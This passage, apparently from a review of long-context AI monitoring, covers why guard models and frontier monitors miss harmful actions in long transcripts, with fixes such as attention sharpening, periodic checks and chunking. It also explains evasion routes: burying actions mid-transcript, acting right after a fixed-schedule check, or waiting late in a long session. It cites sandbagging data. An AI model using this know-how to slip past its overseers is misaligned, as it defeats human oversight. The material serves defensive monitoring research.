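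In the earlier example, a token that scored 10 points above a million others received about 2% of the attention. With $\tau = 0.5$, the gap of 10 becomes 20, and the same token receives 99.8%. But if a harmless token scores highest, sharpening takes attention away from the needle, so Chen and colleagues apply it only to heads that reliably favour needles.

They tested the method on texts they had not used to choose its settings. They scored it by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful:

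$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Mean F1 across the six models and all lengths rose from 64.9 to 76.4, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 16.9% to 21.9%. NemotronGuardV2 gained the most, from 48.4 to 75.0. PolyGuard, which was already robust, gained about one point.

Sharpening recovered only part of the loss at the longest length. The best single setting raised mean F1 at 32,768 words from 40.2 to 56.2, still below the 82.7 that the unmodified models scored at 256 words. Splitting the input into chunks did better but required more computation.

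In the deployed version, the guard model first reads the text normally and runs again with sharpening only if the first verdict is "safe". In total, this uses 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single reading. The operator also needs access to the model's attention operations, which rules out guard models available only as an online service.

### Losses at a few thousand tokens

Some guard models lose much of their recall long before 32,768 words. LlamaGuard4's recall fell from 55.50% at 256 words to 25.05% at 1,024. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found the same model fragile in a more realistic setting. Many AI products search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The study added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and compared five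 monitors' verdicts with and without the passages.

On average, the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. For LlamaGuard4, 24% of verdicts changed, and about nine in ten of those changes were for the worse. On harmless questions, most changes corrected a wrong verdict, so harmless text seems to make monitors more likely to answer "safe" whatever the question. This agrees with most of Chen and colleagues' results, in which false alarms were rarer.

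Chen and colleagues found that performance kept declining as more text was added, whereas She and colleagues found that one passage caused most of the drop and that going up to ten added little. Position may explain part of the difference. Guard models do worst when the needle is away from the ends of the input, which is where Chen and colleagues placed most of theirs, while She and colleagues used a fixed template to combine the question and the passages.

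Simple fixes helped little. Making the general model GPT-oss-120B reason longer cut the share of changed verdicts on questions by only about half a percentage point. Telling the monitors to ignore retrieved documents reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five, but for four of the five, a larger share of the changes were for the worse.

Dilution also affects general models not trained as safety classifiers. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, Technical University of Munich, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on numbered lists of sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments. Each model had to return the numbers of the sentences that were toxic, offensive or hateful. The main tests used inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens, with 128 random lists for each setting.

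When the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, both recall and precision fell. The models still returned roughly the right number of sentences, but more of them were the wrong ones. A monitor that only estimates how much harm a text contains could therefore look more accurate than one that has to identify the harmful sentences.

When Llama 3 classified the same sentences one at a time, it caught 98% of the toxic ones but labelled 37% of all sentences toxic, when only 11% were. Classifying many sentences together reduced these false positives but also lowered recall.

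Position also affected recall here, but in a different pattern from the guard models. Recall was generally highest for harmful sentences in the first third of the list and lowest for those in the last third. Explicit abuse was also easier to find than implied abuse. In the one-at-a-time test on offensive language, Qwen2.5 caught 87% of the explicit cases and 59% of the implicit ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser repeated the tests that varied the share of harmful sentences, using Qwen2.5 and Mistral at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens, and found the same patterns. But even the sparsest lists in those tests were 5% harmful, a far higher share than a single harmful command would make up in a long transcript.

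### Synthetic filler and the distance to a million tokens

A harmful request between two unrelated encyclopedia passages is an artificial case. Chen and colleagues tested six guard models with other filler to see whether Wikipedia text was causing the decline. As length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, mean recall fell from 69% to 27% in real chatbot conversations, from 84% to 49% in computer code and from 72% to 39% in Chinese Wikipedia text. The decline therefore doesn't depend on English encyclopedia prose, but in each case the harmful request was still inserted into text written for another purpose.

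Real inputs could be harder or easier than needle tests. Harm that fits naturally into a document may be harder to notice than an inserted needle, as Chroma's results with coherent prose suggest. But many long harmful prompts are harmful throughout. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a simple text classifier on existing prompts of more than 1,000 tokens from a safety benchmark. It did about equally well whether it read the first, middle or last 256 tokens, which suggests that the harmful topic ran through the whole prompt. Needle tests are a poor guide to accuracy on such prompts, because a monitor could detect the harm from almost any part.

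Ronchetti also found a failure in kNNGuard that dilution doesn't explain. kNNGuard compares a new prompt's activations with those of stored safe and unsafe examples. Activations shift as prompts get longer, so a long prompt no longer resembles the short examples, whether it is safe or harmful. On long prompts, the chance that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one averaged 0.554 with short stored examples and 0.722 with longer ones. Guessing would give 0.5.

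The largest gap in the evidence is length, since a million tokens is about 18 to 24 times as long as the longest texts in Chen and colleagues' main test, or more than four further doublings. A 100-word needle that made up 0.3% of those texts would make up less than 0.02% of a million-token input. The most robust models also lost recall faster at the end of the tested range than earlier, with GPT-OSS-SafeGuard losing 10 points and PolyGuard losing 24 in the last doubling alone. Extrapolating these losses to a million tokens would be guesswork, but they give no sign that recall is about to level off.

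## Giving a whole agent transcript to a frontier model

A prompted monitor built on a frontier model has a window of about a million tokens, so it can read the full record of many coding sessions in one request. That is far more text than Chen and colleagues gave the guard models. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro all missed dangerous actions more often in long transcripts than in short ones.

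Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since superseded all three models with the Claude Fable, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families, so the study's figures describe the best monitors of early 2026.

### An inserted command and a padded transcript

Martin and Roger used an instruction similar to one Anthropic uses to review transcripts automatically after the fact. They listed categories of harm, such as sabotage, deception and weakened security, and asked the monitor whether the transcript contained any of them. The transcript came next, followed by guidance on being suspicious but balanced and on which legitimate activities not to flag. The reply had to begin with "true" or "false", so a model that didn't reason first had to judge the whole transcript before writing anything else.

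For one test, Martin and Roger took a clean transcript from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and added a harmful command to one of the agent's existing command-line calls. The command either sent some of the user's data to an address on Amazon's cloud or downloaded a script from another address and ran it. Martin and Roger describe these attacks as obvious, but all three models were much worse at detecting them in a long transcript than in a short one, and none caught every attack at the longer length.

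The other test used transcripts from MonitorBench, a dataset in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous, such as disabling a firewall. Martin and Roger kept each attack transcript whole and added clean Claude Code transcripts before it or on both sides. With 800,000 harmless tokens in front, the three models missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts.

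The two tests probably require different skills. An inserted command has nothing to do with the work around it, so a monitor can catch it because it is out of place. Disabling a firewall may be a normal step in some tasks, so the monitor has to compare it with what the user wanted. Several of the remedies Martin and Roger tried helped with the inserted commands but not with the MonitorBench attacks.

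### Reading a ratio of miss rates

"2 to 30 times more often" is a ratio of miss rates, so readers can infer little from it about how many attacks a monitor catches. The table shows two hypothetical monitors.

| Monitor | Miss rate, short transcripts | Miss rate, long transcripts | Ratio | Recall, short | Recall, long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1% | 30% | 30 | 99% | 70% |
| B | 40% | 80% | 2 | 60% | 20% |

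Monitor A is better at both lengths and loses fewer points of recall (29 against 40), even though its ratio is much worse. An operator who chose by the ratio alone would pick the other monitor, which misses four out of five attacks in long transcripts.

The ratio does limit how high the original miss rate could have been. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so if misses become $R$ times as common, the original rate was at most $1/R$. A model whose misses rose 30-fold must have missed no more than 3.3% of the attacks in the original transcripts, while one whose misses only doubled could have missed up to half. The monitor with the largest ratio in the study was therefore very accurate on short transcripts, but it may not have been the worst on long ones.

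Large ratios are also sensitive to small changes in the number of misses at the short length. If a monitor misses 1 attack in 100 at the short length and 30 in 100 at the long length, the ratio is 30. One more miss at the short length would halve the ratio to 15, although the monitor's performance would have hardly changed.

### Harm in the middle of a transcript

Detection was lowest on MonitorBench transcripts with padding on both sides. With 500,000 tokens before the attack transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor that answered without reasoning caught only 5% of the attacks. Martin and Roger had tuned their monitors to flag fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. If this monitor's false-positive rate was close to that limit, it flagged attacks only about two and a half times as often as harmless transcripts. Opus 4.6 lost much less recall with extended thinking, which lets the model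 write out its reasoning before answering.

Martin and Roger also moved the inserted command to different places in the transcript. It was hardest to detect in the middle, and the effect was again stronger without reasoning. Guard models also had the most trouble with the middle of long prompts, though their task was to detect a harmful request in encyclopedia text, not a command in a coding session.

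The text after a harmful action, like the text before it, seems to affect whether a monitor detects the action. When Martin and Roger cut the transcript immediately after an inserted command, the models could identify the command. A monitor that misses the same command in the finished transcript can therefore recognise the harm, but fails to find it when the agent's later work follows.

This is a disadvantage for monitors that review finished sessions, because most of the actions they judge are far from both ends of the transcript. A blocking monitor always judges the newest action. If an agent uploads a customer database in the second hour of a ten-hour session, the blocking monitor reads the upload command last, while the reviewing monitor also reads the eight hours of work that follow it.

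Models can still miss attacks that come near the end of the input. In the test with 800,000 tokens in front, the attack transcript came last and the models still missed more attacks. Martin and Roger point out that a misaligned agent not quite capable enough to get past the monitor in a short session might succeed by waiting until late in a long one.

### Reasoning before the verdict

More reasoning usually raised recall, but not for every model or test. Opus 4.6 didn't reason more when given a larger reasoning budget. The budget is only a maximum, so raising it has no effect on a model that stops before reaching it. GPT-5.4 did no better with a larger budget on the MonitorBench transcripts with padding in front.

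Reasoning helps, perhaps partly because it gives the model better clues to search with. If the model first writes that it should check for uploads to unfamiliar addresses, that sentence matches an upload command much more closely than the original question does, and Chroma's retrieval tests suggest that a closer match makes the command easier to find. This would also explain why reasoning has limits, since the model still has to think of the right kind of harm to look for.

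Longer reasoning barely helped in tests by She and colleagues, but their inputs were short, so the model had far less text to search and perhaps less to gain from checking it again.

### Reminders within the transcript

The models could identify an inserted command when the transcript stopped right after it, so Martin and Roger tried to recreate that situation inside the full transcript. After every tool call, they inserted a reminder to look for malicious actions.

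A language model's computation at each token can use only the text up to that point. Without reminders, the model may treat the command as routine and then have to find it again hundreds of thousands of tokens later. A reminder directly after the command gives the model a chance to detect the problem while the command is recent. Its final verdict can then use the computation at the reminder as well as the command itself. This explanation fits the result that led Martin and Roger to try reminders, but the experiment doesn't test it.

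Reminders helped the models catch obvious attacks, but not the MonitorBench attacks with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. A reminder to look for malicious actions may be enough for a model to notice a strange upload, but it adds no information about whether disabling a firewall was part of the job.

*How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) suggests that instructions can lose their effect in long inputs even when nothing is hidden. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the small model GPT-5.4-mini, had to audit code according to a written procedure. It passed 8 of 10 runs when the context held about 11,000 characters, and 3 of 10 when it held about 299,000 characters of relevant material, or roughly 75,000 tokens. The failures tracked in the study include requirements the agent lost along the way and checks it carried out badly. Ten runs per condition is a small sample, and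 an audit is a longer job than a true-or-false verdict. But a monitor also works from a written list of things to check, which it usually receives before the transcript.

Reminders also take up space. A 30-token reminder after each of 2,000 tool calls adds 60,000 tokens, which is 6% of a million-token window. A transcript that barely fits without reminders would have to be cut to make room for them.

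### Checking at several points

A monitor can read the transcript several times as it grows, instead of once at the end. Martin and Roger call this incremental monitoring. They give the monitor everything up to a certain action, then repeat this at later actions. Running the monitor after every action is expensive, so they also tested running it after only some actions, a method described in Anthropic's sabotage risk report. More frequent checks improved detection because they let the monitor read harmful actions while these were still recent.

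Unlike a monitor that reads only the latest action, this monitor receives the whole history, so it can check whether the user asked for an upload. It also has more than one chance to flag a command, because a command it misses at one check is still in the transcript at the next, though further from the end.

How recent an action is when the monitor first reads it depends on the spacing of the checks. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and the monitor runs after every 50th. That makes 20 checks, and no harmful action has more than 49 later actions after it at its first check. If the operator instead checks after a random 2% of actions, the average number of checks is the same, but the gaps vary. The chance that a harmful action already has at least 50 later actions after it at its first check is

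$$(1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.36$$

An agent can't predict random checks. If it knew that checks followed a fixed schedule, it could take a harmful action just after one and do harmless work until the next.

Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check had a 2% false-positive rate and the checks were independent, the share of harmless sessions with at least one alarm after 20 checks would be

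$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 0.33$$

The real figure would be lower, because consecutive checks cover mostly the same text and would often produce the same verdict, but it could still be well above 2%. A fair comparison between one check and 20 would hold the false-positive rate per session constant by raising the threshold for a flag in each of the 20 checks. That might remove some of the gain in recall.

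Frequent checks limit how much text follows a harmful action, but they don't reduce the text before it, which also causes misses. An attack at the end of a long session still comes after hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Frequent checks are also expensive, although Ferrao and Kumar (2026), in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, made checks after every action 3.7 times faster for one monitor by reusing its earlier computation.

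### Fine-tuning on two kinds of data

Developers rarely train models to classify very long transcripts, so training them to do this could in principle fix the problem at its source. Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a 2025 model already several generations old, on monitoring tasks of 65,000 tokens, using two kinds of training data.

The first training set consisted of real transcripts with synthetic one-line attacks inserted, and used the same instruction as the tests. Training on it greatly improved recall on the inserted commands, which closely resembled the training examples. It produced no statistically significant improvement on MonitorBench transcripts with padding in front. Martin and Roger suspect the model mainly became more sensitive to command-line calls that look out of place.

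The other kind of data contained no attacks. A program generated long artificial records, such as a log of company spending, along with a policy stating which employees needed approval for which transactions. The model had to judge the log against the policy. Like monitoring, this task involves checking a long record for violations of a set of rules, and a program can produce as many correctly labelled examples as a developer wants. If the difficulty lay only in searching a long text, practice on spending logs should also help with coding transcripts. Training on the best version of this data slightly improved the model's performance on inserted commands but made it worse on the padded MonitorBench transcripts. Using a wider variety of logs also failed.

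Martin and Roger conclude that neither dataset is good enough to train a real monitor. But they take the large gain on inserted commands as a sign that models can classify long transcripts better than they do with a prompt alone. That seems reasonable for attacks of the kind the model trained on. The experiments provide no evidence of such unused ability for subtle attacks, but they don't rule out that a newer model, or training on transcripts closer to 800,000 tokens, would do better.

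### False alarms, filler and the kind of harm tested

Martin and Roger adjusted the instruction slightly for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they didn't measure the rate precisely. One model might have had a false-positive rate of 0.2% and another 1.8%, and the first would then miss more attacks just because it flagged fewer transcripts. They therefore trust comparisons of the same model at different transcript lengths more than comparisons between models. A precise measurement would have been expensive, because showing with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 2% takes about 150 clean transcripts with no false alarms, or 75 million tokens if each transcript has 500,000.

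Comparisons within one model are also hard to interpret, because a model may become more inclined to answer "false" as transcripts grow, whether or not they contain harm, as most guard models did. A monitor that answers only "true" or "false" has no threshold an operator could lower to compensate, so the tests can't show whether it has only become more reluctant to flag harm or can no longer distinguish harm from ordinary work. Numerical scores don't always solve this problem. In *Paranoid Monitors*, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores than malicious ones beyond 30,000 tokens.

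Researchers can now measure the false alarms more directly. *Releasing Benign Trajectories for MonitoringBench* introduces honest agent transcripts paired with attack transcripts from MonitoringBench, which is probably the collection that Martin and Roger used. Adding the same filler to both transcripts in each pair would show whether length also changes a monitor's verdicts on honest work.

The filler came from one author's Claude Code sessions, so it reflects one person's projects and habits and one agent's style of working. The harm might be harder to find in sessions with many legitimate uploads, deletions and permission changes, because these would add distractors. Guard models lost recall in every kind of filler that Chen and colleagues tried, but there is no such comparison here for frontier models.

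Joining separate transcripts also produces a record unlike most long sessions, because the monitor reads a series of unrelated jobs, one of which contains an attack. In a single long job, whether a later action is harmful may depend on something the user said early on, so the monitor has to keep track of the history as well as search it. But a coherent job may also make it easier to detect when the agent departs from its task. The padded transcripts can't show which effect is larger.

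Each attack took up a short stretch of the transcript. Martin and Roger expect that attacks spread over the whole session could be even harder to detect, but they didn't test any.

### Results from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 800,000-token tests on late-2026 models. The closest results, from *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (November 2026), are for a different task. Frontier models read full conversations that had ended in harmful behavior and had to identify the messages researchers had planted to cause it. GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the right messages in 2,516 of 2,520 conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in all 1,779 conversations it answered, but refused the other 741.

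These scores show that current models can read a whole transcript very accurately under favourable conditions. Every conversation in the test contained harm, so the models only had to find its source, whereas a monitor mostly reads harmless transcripts and has to decide whether anything is wrong. The results also don't show how accuracy changes with length. In another of the study's settings, removing the messages that Astra identified as the cause left violations in 9% of cases, the same as a rival method called CDA, but Astra selected 5.4 messages on average and CDA only 2.7.

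Fable 5.1's refusals would be a serious problem for an operator whose software treated them as "nothing found". The conversations were all harmful, and the model gave no verdict on 29% of them, so even if it was right every time it answered, its recall would be 71%. The operator could avoid this by treating a refusal as a skipped check and sending the transcript to another model.

Evidence from smaller models suggests that one monitor's results are a poor guide to another's. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models on artificial agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. When the models received a pair of transcripts and a rule for judging them, only Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B became less accurate as the transcripts grew, losing up to 39 points. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points, so the average, which declined smoothly, matched none of the seven. A 64-turn transcript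 is also short compared with a coding session of 500,000 tokens, and a model that stays accurate up to 64 turns may still fail on longer transcripts.

The same experiment also shows that a monitor can look unaffected by length when it isn't working at all. When the models had only one transcript to read, they scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, which is no better than guessing. The transcripts were designed so that a single one contained nothing to distinguish the two classes, so adding harmless turns couldn't lower accuracy further.

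The companies that run these monitors could provide more informative results, but they publish little. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have released any information on how they review their internal agents' transcripts. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filters discard some of the flags. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks and a later filter keeps 80% of those, reviewers see only 72% of the attacks. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI notes that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

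GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. It also recommends that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. None of these recommendations specifically covers recall by transcript length, and an overall figure can hide a large drop in recall on long transcripts. If 90% of the test transcripts are short and a monitor catches 95% of the attacks in them, its overall recall will be 87.5% even if it catches only 20% of the attacks in the long ones.

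## Splitting the input into chunks

Guard models and frontier models both detect a harmful passage more reliably in a short text than in a long one. Developers can therefore split a long input into chunks and have the monitor judge each one separately. The monitor still processes the whole input, but with only a little filler at a time.

The builder chooses the chunk size and how much neighbouring chunks overlap. The monitor scores each chunk, and an aggregation rule combines the scores into one verdict on the whole input. The simplest rule flags the input if the monitor flags any chunk.

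### Chunk size and overlap

Splitting an input of $L$ words into chunks of $W$ words makes a harmful passage's share of its chunk $L/W$ times its share of the full input. For a 32,768-word input and 256-word chunks, that is a factor of 128. Splitting therefore reverses the dilution that causes most of the guard models' misses.

The right chunk size depends on the monitor. WildGuard had lost most of its recall by 4,096 words, so it needs chunks of a few hundred words. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard had lost only about 2 points at that length, so it could read a million tokens in 150 to 200 chunks of 4,096 words instead of 2,300 to 3,100 chunks of 256 words. Larger chunks also keep more of the context that explains a passage.

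Smaller chunks cut more passages in two. If chunks of $W$ tokens don't overlap and a passage of $n$ tokens is equally likely to start anywhere, the probability that a boundary splits it is $(n-1)/W$. For a 100-token passage, that is about 2.5% with chunks of 4,000 tokens and 19% with chunks of 512. Each half may look harmless, for instance when the boundary separates an upload command from the address it sends the files to.

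Overlap prevents this by repeating the last $O$ tokens of each chunk at the start of the next. Any passage of up to $O$ tokens then appears whole in at least one chunk. The number of chunks is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{L - O}{W - O} \right\rceil$$

and for a long input the total number of tokens the monitor reads is about

$$L \times \frac{W}{W - O}$$

Overlapping neighboring chunks by a tenth of their length adds 11% to the number of tokens the monitor processes. An overlap of a quarter adds 33%, and an overlap of a half doubles the total. With chunks of 4,000 tokens, an overlap of a tenth keeps any passage of up to 400 tokens whole in at least one chunk.

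*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a half-overlapping scan with a small model that answers questions about documents. With 312-token windows, a 1,000-token document required 6 calls and an 1,800-token document required 11, as the formula predicts. Using the highest-scoring window improved results by about 12 points over cutting the document off at the model's 512-token limit.

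More overlap between chunks doesn't always improve accuracy. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text using 512-token windows with overlaps from 0% to 95%. Accuracy peaked at 50% overlap for one group of detectors and about 20% for another, and nearby settings gave similar results. These tests may understate how much overlap helps in detecting a single short passage, because signs of AI writing probably run through a whole text.

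In an agent transcript, the builder can avoid many bad cuts by placing boundaries between messages and keeping each tool call with its result. Overlapping chunks are still useful when a single message, such as one containing a large file, is longer than a chunk.

### Results with guard models

Chen and colleagues divided their padded test texts into non-overlapping chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagged a text if the guard model flagged any chunk. The table shows averages across six guard models, and F1 again combines recall and precision.

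| Chunk size | Chunks in 32,768 words | F1, 256 words | F1, 32,768 words | False-positive rate, 32,768 words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 words | 512 | 81.5 | 76.1 | 75.5% |
| 128 words | 256 | 81.9 | 77.4 | 57.7% |
| 256 words | 128 | 81.7 | 78.1 | 45.4% |
| 512 words | 64 | 81.7 | 77.5 | 34.9% |

Mean F1 at the longest length was 40.2 without chunking, so chunking recovered most of the loss there. Chunking did not improve F1 at the shortest length.

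F1 is a poor guide to choosing between the four chunk sizes. It barely differs between them, although the smallest chunks produced more than twice as many false alarms as the largest. Smaller chunks must also have caught more harmful texts, which raises F1 considerably because 58% of the test texts were harmful. If only one text in 50 were harmful, fewer than one in 20 flags would be correct for a monitor with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 34.9%.

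Ordinary text might cause even more false alarms, because an operator can't screen users' documents in advance as Chen and colleagues screened their filler.

In Chen and colleagues' deployed version, the guard model first judges the whole text, and the software accepts the verdict if it is "unsafe". Otherwise, the software looks up a chunk size based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a reply, and the guard model judges the chunks. For some texts, the lookup table specifies no chunking. Chen and colleagues chose these settings on 70% of their needles, then tested them on the remaining needles and on four other benchmarks.

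The six guard models' mean score across the five tests rose from 61.8 to 83.6, but the gains varied widely between models.

| Guard model | Mean gain, points |
|---|---:|
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 40.0 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 40.0 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 26.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 22.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 1.8 |
| PolyGuard-7B | −0.1 |

Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard already had the highest scores without chunking, so they had less room to improve. YuFeng-XGuard's figure is misleading because most of its gain came from one set of attacks, where 88% of its answers without chunking were unreadable. On the other four tests, it gained 6 points on average.

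The overall mean also combines F1 on three tests with recall on two that contain only attacks. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100% on those two, so they don't measure whether chunking increases false positives. On the main test, the mean false-positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%.

Chunking itself, not matching the chunk size to the text, produced most of the benefit. A single fixed setting for each model raised the mean score to 82.2, 1.4 points below the full method. Chunking also helped when the filler wasn't English encyclopedia text. Mean F1 rose from 47 to 71 in chatbot conversations, from 68 to 80 in computer code and from 57 to 74 in Chinese Wikipedia text.

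The full method processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single reading for 256-word inputs and 2.94 times as many for 32,768-word inputs. At the longer length, reading the whole text and then all its chunks accounts for a factor of two. The rest probably comes from repeating the guard model's instructions with every chunk.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found a similar benefit in a more practical test. The researchers placed each of 94 hateful texts among three harmless news passages, creating inputs of roughly 1,200 words, and asked AI models to translate them. A guard model screened each input either whole or in chunks of up to 300 words. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 still gave a harmful response.

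| Monitor | Whole input | Chunks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 5.3% | 1.1% |

These figures aren't miss rates, because GPT-5.2 could also refuse a request the monitor had let through. The news passages were 250 to 350 words long, so some of the cuts probably fell near the boundaries between texts, which would make the harmful text easier to isolate. The test also didn't measure false alarms.

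### Results with agent transcripts

An experiment in August 2026 tested chunking on 553 agent transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from MALT, a dataset by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Of these, 293 were harmless and the rest showed behavior that METR classes as sandbagging, which broadly means that a model deliberately performs below its ability.

The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model with a million-token window. It gave each transcript a deception score from 0 to 100, once after reading the whole transcript and once after reading it in chunks of 20 consecutive messages. The chunked version used the highest chunk score as the transcript's score. Both versions flagged transcripts at a threshold of 50.

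| Behavior | Share of the whole-transcript monitor's misses that chunking caught |
|---|---:|
| Solving only part of a problem | About 93% |
| Pretending to be a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refusing the task | About 45% |
| Sabotaging the task | Small gain |
| Reasoning about unnecessary aspects of the task | 0% (both missed all 53) |
| Giving up despite having resources left | 0% (both missed all 17) |

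Each of these transcripts fit within the model's context window, so the window limit doesn't explain why chunking helped. The researchers suggest that the behaviors with the largest gains were concentrated in a few messages, which chunking separated from the rest, but they didn't measure this.

Chunking can't help a monitor that fails to recognise a behavior at all. In the two categories that both versions missed entirely, the scores were close to zero even when the monitor read only 20 messages at a time. A better instruction or a stronger model might help more here than a different chunk size. In some cases, the evidence may also have been spread over several chunks.

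The chunked monitor raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts, although its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1%. The experiment was a 30-hour project with about 50 transcripts in most categories, and it tested only one monitor, one chunk size and one threshold. Most of the sandbagging was prompted by an instruction, which the researchers removed before the monitor read the transcript. Models that sandbag on their own might be harder to catch.

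### How false alarms accumulate

False alarms add up over chunks as they do over repeated checks of a growing transcript. If the errors are independent, a false-positive rate of $p$ per harmless chunk becomes $1 - (1 - p)^N$ over $N$ chunks. A million-token input contains 250 chunks of 4,000 tokens, so a monitor with a rate of 0.1% per chunk would flag 22% of harmless inputs of that length, and a rate of 1% would raise this to 92%.

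To keep the rate for the whole input at $\alpha$, the builder needs a rate per chunk of

$$p = 1 - (1 - \alpha)^{1/N}$$

To keep the false-positive rate at 1% for an input of 250 chunks, the rate per chunk has to be about 0.004%, or one false alarm in 25,000 harmless chunks. The builder can reach this rate by raising the threshold, but this reduces recall. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful chunks follow two bell curves of equal width, and the monitor catches 95% of harmful chunks at a 1% false-positive rate per chunk. The table shows its recall on an input with one harmful chunk when the false-positive rate for the whole input has to stay at 1%.

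| Chunks in the input | False-positive rate allowed per chunk | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 73% |
| 250 | 0.004% | 51% |
| 2,500 | 0.0004% | 31% |

A monitor that splits its input into chunks can therefore still lose accuracy as the input grows. In this example, recall falls because the threshold has to rise, even though the harmful chunk is as easy to recognise as before. Larger chunks allow a lower threshold, but they bring back some of the dilution.

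Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured how false alarms build up in a small classifier that looks for malicious instructions hidden in documents. The classifier scores overlapping 15-word windows and uses the highest score for the whole document. They tested 500 harmless and 500 harmful documents at each length, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The table's last column gives the false-positive rate predicted from the result at 20 words, assuming that errors in different windows are independent.

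| Words | Windows in a harmless document | Measured false-positive rate | Rate if errors were independent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 45% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

At 2,000 words, the classifier flagged every harmless document, but it still scored a random harmful document above a random harmless one 99.8% of the time. With a threshold just high enough to avoid every false alarm in the test, it would have caught 96.8% of the harmful documents. Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that longer documents need their own thresholds. Raising the threshold works well here because harmful and harmless windows scored very differently, which may not be true for subtler harm.

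### When errors are correlated

The measured false alarm rates at 100 and 500 words are lower than they would be if each chunk triggered false alarms independently, probably because false alarms cluster. Neighbouring chunks share most of their words, and an unusual document can trigger several alarms while most others trigger none. A security manual, for example, might contain dozens of chunks that look like attacks.

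Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, found the same pattern in a probe that checks an agent before each of its outputs, so the checks cover successive steps of an episode instead of separate chunks. Each check had a 5% false-positive rate. If the errors had been independent, the probe would have flagged 69% of episodes. The errors clustered, but the probe still flagged 59%.

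If errors were perfectly correlated, every chunk of a harmless input would get the same verdict, so the false-positive rate for the whole input would equal the rate per chunk. In practice, the whole-input rate usually falls between this and the rate for independent errors. The formula therefore often overestimates the false-positive rate, but a builder has to test whole inputs to find out by how much.

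Clustering also concentrates false alarms on certain users. A monitor that flags 1% of inputs may flag nearly everything a security researcher sends and almost nothing from anyone else.

Misses can be correlated too. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful chunks and its errors are independent, it catches at least one of five harmful chunks 99.97% of the time. If all five contain the same kind of harm, and the monitor either always or never detects that kind, the rate stays at 80%.

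A builder can account for clustering by calibrating the threshold on whole inputs instead of single chunks. The monitor scores every chunk of many long, harmless inputs, and the builder records the highest score for each input. A threshold that only 1% of these maximum scores exceed gives roughly a 1% false-positive rate on similar inputs of the same length. This works no matter how the errors are correlated, but the builder needs a few hundred harmless inputs for each range of lengths.

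A different team's paper, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used this approach to detect malicious instructions in web pages. The detector reads overlapping windows of 512 tokens and compares the highest score with a threshold set on whole pages. Its false-positive rate stayed between 0.83% and 1.24%, with F1 between 90 and 98. These results aren't due to the threshold alone, because the detector had also trained on pairs of pages that were identical except for the malicious instruction.

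### Combining the chunk scores

Taking the maximum chunk score is the natural choice when a single chunk may contain all the evidence, but one mistakenly high score can flag the entire input.

Averaging the chunk scores reduces the effect of isolated errors but brings back dilution. Suppose one harmful chunk scores 0.99 and the other 249 score 0.02. The average is 0.024, barely above the 0.02 a harmless input would get. Averaging suits harm that runs through the whole text, such as a long conversation about building a weapon.

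A compromise is to average only the highest scores. *CORTEX* (2026), which rates the quality of documents, averages the top share $\rho$ of $J$ chunk scores, so the number it uses is

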